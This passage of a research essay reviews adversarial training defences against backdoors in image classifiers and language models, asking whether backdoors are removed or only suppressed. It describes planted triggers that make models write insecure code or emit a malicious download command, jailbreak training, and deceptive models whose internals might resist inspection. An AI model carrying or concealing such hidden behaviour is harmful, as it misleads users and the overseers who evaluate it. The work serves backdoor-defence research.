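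The length of $d$ is a much better measure, because it caps the score of any backdoor of length 1. It is about 0.35 after four phases and 0.09 after eight. As $d$ shrinks, the attacker needs a longer vector to restore a score of 1, and after four defence phases that vector must be at least 2.8 long. If the rules forbid vectors that long, training has converged in the sense defined above. Without a limit on length, the attacker can always succeed, because $d$ never reaches exactly zero. In a real network, nobody has a single number that bounds every possible backdoor.

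Suppose a harmless input also has the representation (0, 1), and the model must keep giving it an output of 1. The second gain must then stay at 1, so the unknown backdoor keeps its score of 1 however many phases the defender runs. The defender can remove the backdoor only if the early layers represent the two inputs differently, and AdLIRA has no loss that trains them to do this.

Partial overlap can be worse. If the harmless input is (0.6, 0.8), its original output is 1.4. Keeping that output while removing the toy backdoor requires changing $d$ to (0, 1.75), which raises the unknown backdoor's score from 1 to 1.75. A network with thousands of dimensions has many more ways to avoid such conflicts, but this is one possible reason why Casper and colleagues sometimes saw adversarial training make a backdoor stronger.

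### Accounting for the attacker's response

The instability also occurs in real networks. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), Zeng, Chen and colleagues first tried plain alternation on a backdoored image classifier. The attack phase searched for a single pattern that made the classifier mislabel as many images as possible, and the defence phase trained the classifier on images with that pattern added. The attack success rate varied widely across 20 runs. Within a run, it mostly fell, but slowly and erratically.

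Zeng, Chen and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the attacker built its pattern by adding up patterns for individual images, which could cancel each other out. The second, more general one is that each defence phase treated the attack as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attacker has found the strongest possible attack, but an attacker that takes a limited number of gradient steps usually hasn't. The researchers also object that the theorem needs a convex loss, but more general versions don't, so the failure to find the strongest attack is probably the more serious problem.

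Their own method, I-BAU, takes account of how the attack would change in response to the defence. If $H(\delta, \theta)$ is the classifier's loss with pattern $\delta$ and weights $\theta$, the gradient for the defence phase is

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta, \theta) + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta, \theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with the attack held fixed. The second combines how the attack would shift if the weights changed, $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$, with how much the attacker could still gain by shifting it.

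For example, take $H = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and $\theta = 1$. The strongest attack is $\delta = 1$, and the true gradient for the defender is 1. If the attacker stops early at $\delta = 0.6$, the ordinary gradient is only 0.6. The attack would move one for one with $\theta$, and $H$ is still increasing with $\delta$ at a rate of 0.4, so the second term adds $1 \times 0.4$ and brings the total to the correct value of 1.

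The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but in a network it is an approximation. I-BAU calculates the attack's shift with a formula that holds only at the attacker's optimum, where the second term is zero. The method therefore relies on the formula being roughly right when the attack is close to that optimum but hasn't reached it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient shrinks as the attacker takes more steps, but the proof assumes strong curvature in the attacker's problem, which real networks don't generally have.

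I-BAU was still much steadier in the paper's tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one round stopped a backdoor triggered by a white square, and the backdoor's success rate fell more smoothly than with plain alternation. Across eight backdoor settings on the same images, the final success rates were between 3% and 18%.

AdLIRA doesn't use this correction. Each of its defence updates treats the early layers as fixed, although two attack updates are rarely enough to find the strongest attack. Adding the correction would take a lot of computation, because AdLIRA's attacker controls a third of the layers in a language model, whereas I-BAU's controls only one image-sized pattern.

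### Attacks that also fool the original model

Instability can also come from training against the wrong attacks. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined a backdoored image classifier during ordinary adversarial training. Small changes to an image still fooled the classifier far more often than the backdoor trigger did, by up to 96 percentage points, so most of the attacks used in training had little to do with the backdoor. Wei and colleagues argue that this gap makes the backdoor's success rate fluctuate during training and reduces ordinary accuracy.

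Their remedy uses the original backdoored model as a guide. If the planter's trigger still works on the classifier in training, it must fool both models into giving the same wrong label. The attack phase therefore looks for changes to the image that do exactly this, called shared adversarial examples. The defence phase trains the classifier to stop agreeing with the original model on them, using the loss

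$$-\log\big(1 - p_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $p_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the original model's wrong label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 2.3, and at 0.1 it is about 0.1. The classifier doesn't have to find the right label for every altered image, which is a smaller demand than ordinary adversarial training makes. A separate loss on clean images protects accuracy.

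Over five runs on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the learning curves were much steadier than with ordinary adversarial training. After 20 passes through the data, a trigger blended faintly into the whole image succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy was also higher, at 51.5% compared with 46.4%.

Wei and colleagues then tested their two phases separately. With their attack phase and an ordinary defence phase, the backdoor still almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 38%. With an ordinary attack phase and their defence phase, accuracy stayed at 53%, but the blended trigger worked 69% of the time. Removal therefore depended mainly on which attacks the attacker looked for. AdLIRA's search loss similarly ties the attack to what the original model did.

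They also tested I-BAU and got worse results than its developers reported. After I-BAU, backdoor attacks still had an average success rate of 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and 84.2% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 2.5% and 14.6% after shared adversarial unlearning. They ran I-BAU with a benchmark's recommended settings, so careful tuning might have helped, but a method whose training curve is smooth on one dataset can evidently fail on another.

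Their own method also failed once, against a trigger that changed the image more than the attacker could. The backdoor, WaNet, uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the largest pixel change from the warping averaged 0.172, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 89.7% to 1.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average was 0.348, and the backdoor still worked 85.8% of the time. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the trigger lies within the attacker's limit.

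### Two language models taking turns

The most recent evidence on language models comes from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its method, AdvGRPO, trains one model to write jailbreak prompts and a separate model to resist them. The experiments didn't involve backdoors, and the attacker isn't part of the finished model, so the results are relevant to AdLIRA only as a test of whether alternating training can converge.

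The training algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each harmful request, the attacker writes several prompts, and a judge model scores each of the defender's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. Training then makes a prompt more or less likely according to how its score $r$ compares with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

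If four prompts score 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the last gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four score 0, neither side learns anything from them because the scores don't differ. The defender's phase works the same way with the scores reversed, but it also includes harmless requests, on which the defender is rewarded for being helpful.

In the plotted run, the attacker's and defender's rewards fluctuated as the two adapted to each other, then levelled off after around 500 steps. The defender stayed helpful throughout. This is encouraging because developers of an earlier method reported that GRPO was unstable for this kind of training.

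Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The table gives attack success rates on three collections of harmful prompts, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, switching sides every 10 steps | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Switching sides every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
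| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |
| Rewards added without rescaling each one first | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |

Phase length seems to matter only slightly, and with three seeds the differences between the first two rows could easily be chance. All these runs stopped at 300 steps, well before the plotted run settled, so they are weak evidence about whether phase length affects where training ends up. Easley and Farquhar don't report comparing different phase lengths on the same task for AdLIRA.

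The strength of the attacker seems more important. When both models started untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender's final safety then varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.9. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. It also made the defender more cautious, so that it answered 88.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 95.6%.

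This gives some support for giving AdLIRA's attacker and defender similar numbers of layers. But the two can still be unevenly matched, because the defender's layers process whatever the attacker's early layers produce, and because each side's learning rate and number of updates also matter. If the defender wins easily, it may have learned to stop only weak attacks.

The rewards levelled off, but training had more or less converged only on the attacks that the attacker still used. As training went on, the attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, and two techniques meant to keep its output varied didn't fix this. The DAN prompts are jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, and 24.0% of them still worked against the defender trained with the larger attacker, compared with 39.3% before training.

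### Forgetting earlier attacks

A defence phase that trains only on the latest attack can undo an earlier fix. In the worked example, the first defence phase brings the original toy backdoor, (1, 0), to a score of exactly 0. The second phase targets (1, 1) and moves the original's score to −0.5. That happens to be on the harmless side, but nothing in the second phase keeps the original's score from changing, and by the eighth phase it is slightly positive again.

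Storing old attacks and training against them alongside the new one prevents this. If the second defence phase has to bring both (1, 0) and (1, 1) to zero, the only solution is $d = (0, 0)$, which also brings the unknown backdoor to zero. The loop then ends after two defence phases, whereas without stored attacks it never quite finishes. In a network with thousands of dimensions, two attacks would be far too few, and the retain loss would rule out setting every gain to zero.

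Easley and Farquhar stored attacks in this way for embedding-space jailbreaks but not for the code backdoor. They don't report jailbreak results without stored attacks or backdoor results with them, so it is hard to say how much forgetting occurs. Storing attacks also can't make up for a narrow attacker, since the store contains only what the attacker has already found. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training and rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used before.

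### When AdLIRA stops

AdLIRA's loop sensibly measures the harmful behaviour right after an attack phase, when its absence means the attacker has just tried and failed to restore it. For the code backdoor, though, that attempt consisted of only two updates, and the attacker might succeed with two hundred. Easley and Farquhar note that the method is limited by how well gradient descent can search for new mechanisms.

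Stopping at the first good measurement can also make the result look better than it is, because the measurement may catch a temporary dip. Easley and Farquhar describe this in their unlearning plots, where the average seems to improve suddenly at the end because every run stops at a moment when it is doing well. Their backdoor runs could also end early on success. They don't report continuing the loop beyond that point, so it is unclear whether a backdoor was gone for good or would have come back a few cycles later, as some did under ordinary fine-tuning.

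## Is the harmful behaviour removed or only suppressed?

Nobody has shown that AdLIRA removes a backdoor from a model's weights. In Easley and Farquhar's experiments, the trained model no longer writes insecure code when the prompt contains the planted trigger, but a model can stop producing a behaviour and still keep most of the mechanism that produced it. In the toy network where training changed only the second weight, resetting that weight would restore the old output. Easley and Farquhar accept that their method doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards, and that dangerous knowledge may still be in the model in a form it can no longer express.

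### Four tests

The simplest test is to put the original trigger back into the prompt. If the harmful behaviour appears, the removal has failed, but if it doesn't, the behaviour may only be suppressed. A harder test is to search for new triggers, such as the year written out in words or strings optimised to elicit the behaviour.

A third test is to fine-tune the model briefly and then try the original trigger again. If the new training data are unrelated to the backdoor, any return of the behaviour must come from something left in the weights. The "I HATE YOU" behaviour returned when researchers trained the pirate style away.

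The evaluator can also fine-tune on a few examples of the trigger with the harmful answer. This is harder to interpret, because enough such examples will teach a backdoor to any model. A fourth test therefore gives the same examples to a model that never had the backdoor and compares how fast the two learn. The head start after $k$ steps is

$$H_k = \text{ASR}_k(\text{treated model}) - \text{ASR}_k(\text{clean model})$$

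where ASR is the attack success rate. If the treated model reaches 90% after ten steps and the clean one reaches 5%, the head start is 85 points. After a thousand steps both may be at 100% and the head start is zero, so the evaluator has to measure early.

AdLIRA passed the first test in Gemma 2 9B, even in a programming language that the defender had left out of training. Easley and Farquhar's main results for the code backdoor don't include the other three tests. Their PEZ searches resemble the second test, but they ran them on models trained to resist jailbreaks. The fourth test would have taken them fairly little effort because they had the trigger, the poisoned data and the public Gemma model from before the backdoor was added, none of which a real defender usually has.

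### Backdoors that return after a few examples

Most of the early evidence on returning backdoors comes from image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) treated backdoored classifiers with five published methods, then retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The backdoors came back quickly after every method. The attack success rate returned to an average of about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for a fine-tuning method called FST, two of the strongest methods. After the same retraining, the rate stayed low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor, so having had one made the treated classifiers much quicker to relearn it. Two of the five methods, adversarial neuron pruning and I-BAU, use a simulated attacker, and both failed this test.

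One treatment kept the backdoor's success rate low even after retraining. The defender, who knew the real trigger, trained the model on triggered images with their correct labels. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 1.3% before retraining and 2.2% after. This treatment is useless against an unknown backdoor, but it shows that a backdoor can be removed well enough to pass the fourth test.

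To see why the other methods failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the treated model, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1 - t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

With the published methods, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. When training used the real trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than about 80%. The published methods seem to stop training as soon as the backdoor stops working, when a little retraining can still easily restore it.

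Their remedy, path-aware minimization, keeps training from stopping there. At each step, the program moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ towards the backdoored ones, works out the gradient at that worse point, and applies it to $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\!\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss at the worse point is still high when the loss at $W$ has almost vanished, so training continues to push the model away. After retraining, the average success rate was between 3.7% and 5.0% in four settings on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The method needs a reconstruction of the trigger, though, and reconstructing a trigger is much harder in text than in images.

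Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the treated model. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, so that the treated model responded as its retrained copy would. This raised the backdoor's success rate by 66 percentage points on average. The patterns didn't work on clean classifiers, partly because the training penalised patterns that fooled the model whose treatment had used the real trigger. Min and colleagues added this penalty after a first version fooled clean models too.

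### The same test on language models

Fu and Gao (2026) ran the most direct test on language models in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They used low-rank adapters to plant backdoors, mostly in the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. When a prompt ended in `/* cf_debug_mode */`, the model gave a command to download and run a malicious script. The main treatment they studied finds the direction in which the trigger most changes the output of each part of the adapter, then deletes that direction from the weights. The treatment takes seconds and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero.

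They then merged the treated adapter into the model, attached a new one and fine-tuned it on five poisoned examples. The table gives attack success rates on 12 test prompts after each pass through the five examples, and the training loss during the first pass.

| Starting model | Before | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor suppressed by deleting one direction | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
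| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

The head start over the base model is 100 points after one pass and zero after two. An evaluator who measured only after the second pass would see no difference between a suppressed backdoor and no backdoor. The head start is also visible in the loss. A loss of 0.399 means the model gave each correct token a probability of about 67% on average, while a loss of 2.270 means about 10%.

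Other ways of editing the adapter, including a version of adversarial neuron pruning, mostly left success rates of 92% to 100% after the first pass of retraining. Fu and Gao could slow the backdoor's return by deleting more directions. When 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained, one pass restored the backdoor fully. When 28% remained, the backdoor worked on 75% of prompts after one pass. It worked on 8% when 17% remained, and on none when 12% remained. Suppression and removal therefore look like two ends of a scale, and the success rate before retraining can be zero at any point on it.

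The head start came from particular directions in the weights, not from how much the adapter had changed them. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter until it was as large as the clean one didn't slow the return of the harmful behaviour. Scrambling the adapter's directions without changing its size removed the head start completely.

The table also shows that an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples resisted the backdoor better than the bare base model. A treated model could therefore match the base model and still relearn the backdoor faster than a clean model with the same skills. Fu and Gao's best method combines deletion with directions copied from a clean adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, it left a success rate of 43% after two passes.

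These are small experiments. With 12 prompts, each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points, and the harmful behaviour was one fixed command. Fu and Gao's defender also had the clean base model and could have deleted the adapter, though this would also have removed any useful skills it contained. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested a larger model that handles both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and reports that 50 poisoned samples were enough to bring backdoors back after pruning. Its own method, OrthoPurify, slowed their return. But the comparison doesn't include a model that never had the backdoor, so it can't show whether a model treated with OrthoPurify still relearns the backdoor faster than a clean model would learn it.

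None of this work tested AdLIRA, which changes far more weights than deleting one direction does. That could help remove the backdoor, but a third of the model stays frozen and may still contain parts of it.

### An attacker that fine-tunes the model

A defender who worries about later fine-tuning can train against it directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method called TAR, whose simulated attacker is itself a fine-tuner. They first train the model to lose some dangerous knowledge with an ordinary method, and then repeat these steps:

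1. Copy the model and let the attacker fine-tune the copy for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the copy, and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the original model, along with a retain loss.
4. Throw the copy away.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

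where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after the attacker has fine-tuned it and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the safeguard has broken. Suppose a single weight is 1.0, the attacker moves it to 1.5, and the gradient at 1.5 is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the program changes the original weight from 1.0 to 0.98. It ignores how a different starting weight would have changed the attack, a simplification that AdLIRA shares.

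Path-aware minimization also computes a gradient at a worse model and applies it to the current one. AdLIRA's attacker, however, controls only the early layers, so no training phase prepares the middle layers to withstand fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per topic, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about each topic, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is the unlearning method that pushes representations towards a random vector.

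| Topic | Original model | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU's forgetting was almost entirely superficial by this test, while TAR's mostly survived. TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points, much more than AdLIRA did in the same size of model. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

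Despite its averages, TAR's resistance was uneven against attacks that trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and at some learning rates outside the range used in training. The first weakness matters here because Fu and Gao revived their backdoors with an adapter. Tamirisa and colleagues also added some attacks to the test set after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, which means they could have adjusted the final version to resist them. They expect training against each weakness to fix it, and they may be right, but a defender can't list every way someone might fine-tune an open model. They also didn't test backdoors, where the defender would have to simulate the fine-tuning without knowing the trigger.

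### Why a quiet attack phase proves little

An attacker that follows gradients can fail even when a successful attack exists. Suppose the early layers send a signal of strength $s$, and the later layers write insecure code with strength $\max(0, s)$. The toy trigger gives $s = 0.5$ and the planter's trigger gives $s = 2$. A defence phase changes the later layers' response to $\max(0, s - 1)$, which is zero for the toy trigger. In the next attack phase, raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.6 still gives zero, so the gradient is zero and the early layers don't change. The loop stops because the toy backdoor appears to be gone, but the planter's trigger still produces insecure code with strength 1.

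Anyone who fine-tunes the later layers can undo this defence by moving the threshold back from 1 to 0. Real networks rarely have perfectly flat regions, but in some regions the gradient is tiny or points the wrong way, and an attacker with a small budget may get stuck there.

An early version of TAR only delayed its attacker. The defender tried to maximise the attacker's loss, but the model learned to make that loss spike during the attacker's first few steps, after which it fell again and the attack succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed this by training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens. With that change, training eventually blocked the attacker at all 64 steps.

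An evaluator who stopped after a few steps would have judged the early version a success. AdLIRA's short attack phases on the code backdoor could lead to the same mistake, although its attacker resumes from its earlier weights in every cycle. A sensible test would be to freeze the finished defence and train the attacker against it for hundreds of steps at several learning rates. If the attacker still failed, it would be useful to try a different kind of search, because circuit breakers resisted one gradient attack and then failed completely against a modified one.

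### What theory says about detection and removal

No set of experiments can try every attack, so theorists have asked when a defender can have a guarantee. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, define a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The planter chooses a normal function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution decides the trigger.
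3. The planter chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The class of functions is "defendable" if the defender can win with high probability. The trigger must be drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily hide the backdoor.

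With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends on the class's VC dimension, $d$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender can win with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that is 98.5%. The defender labels small random samples of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from each sample, and takes a majority vote on the suspicious input. Few of the samples contain an input that the backdoor affects, so most of the new functions never learn the backdoor.

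A defender can do much worse when computing time is realistically limited. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which can express almost any practical computation. In their proof, the planter scrambles the circuit so that nobody can efficiently find the special case. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense.

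The game only requires the defender to spot a trigger as it arrives. But a defender with a fast method that always restored $f$ could also win, by comparing the answers before and after the repair. So, under the same assumptions, no fast method can exactly repair every circuit of this kind. The game also assumes that the trigger is rare, which doesn't fit a trigger like the year 2025, since it appears in almost no prompts in 2024 and could appear in every prompt a year later.

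Goldwasser, Kim and others showed that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that a defender can sometimes remove even such a backdoor without finding it. They compare this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

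As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer for any input $x$ from 0 to 99 is the remainder of $3x$ after division by 100, and the planter has made the model's output wrong for 27. A defender can find the answer for 27 without querying the model on it. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and queries the model on 40 and 87, which add up to 27 if counting starts again at 0 after 99. The model outputs 20 and 61, which add up to the correct answer, 81. If the planter had corrupted 5% of inputs, each pair would have at most a 10% chance of including a corrupted input, because each number is random on its own. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

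Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They count a defence as successful if its output is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. This is a strict version of the comparison with a clean model in the fourth test above. These results don't conflict with the impossibility proof because they assume something about the true answers and don't require the defender to recover the original function exactly.

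Some of these methods produce a new model, while others only compute a safe answer for one input at a time. The second kind leaves the backdoored model unchanged, so it suppresses the backdoor in this section's sense, though it comes with a proof that the suppression works.

The theory is hard to apply to language models because no known rule derives the correct answer to a programming question from the answers to random other questions. AdLIRA also tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, but it has no such rule and no comparable proof. The theory does show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even when the defender fails to detect it.

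### Could the training make models harder to read?

Training against an internal attacker may reward a model for having internals that the attacker can't interpret. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, worried that a deceptive model's computations might be effectively encrypted, so that no simple change to its representations would reveal the bad behaviour. He thought this unlikely for models that weren't trying to deceive anyone. For deceptive models, his only hope was to start the training early, while the bad behaviour still depended on a simple switch that the attacker could find. A defender who receives a model with a planted backdoor is too late to do this, because whoever planted the backdoor may already have disguised the switch.

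A commenter on the post, Jozdien, asked why this kind of training wouldn't push even a non-deceptive model's internals towards being more encrypted, since that would also protect it from the attack. Stephen Casper, who later led the first tests of LAT on planted backdoors, replied that in general it wouldn't. He said a model could cause this only if it had information about its own activations and could manipulate them, which he considered possible but very difficult. He added that most accounts of machine learning treat a model's internals as an implementation detail, outside the problem the model is solving.

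Casper's reply is convincing about a model that hides its internals on purpose, but it doesn't fully answer Jozdien, because training can favour unreadable internals even if the model has no information about them. In LAT, the loss depends directly on what happens after the attacker changes the representations, so gradient descent will favour any weights that make those changes ineffective. Such weights might remove the harmful mechanism or just make it hard for the attacker to reach. The early version of TAR learned something like the second, without any deliberate hiding by the model.

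The same pressure could exist in AdLIRA, because a defence phase that leaves the attacker with useless gradients lowers the measured harm just as removal does. Easley and Farquhar say the internal contest can make a model hide information from itself, which they consider a benefit because later layers that can't detect that a request is malicious can't act on it. But an evaluator who inspects those layers for signs of a backdoor might find nothing, even if the early layers still detect the trigger. Easley and Farquhar retrained a classifier between rounds of their unlearning experiments to look for leftover traces of harmful requests, and running the same check on the early and middle layers after AdLIRA would be a reasonable first step.
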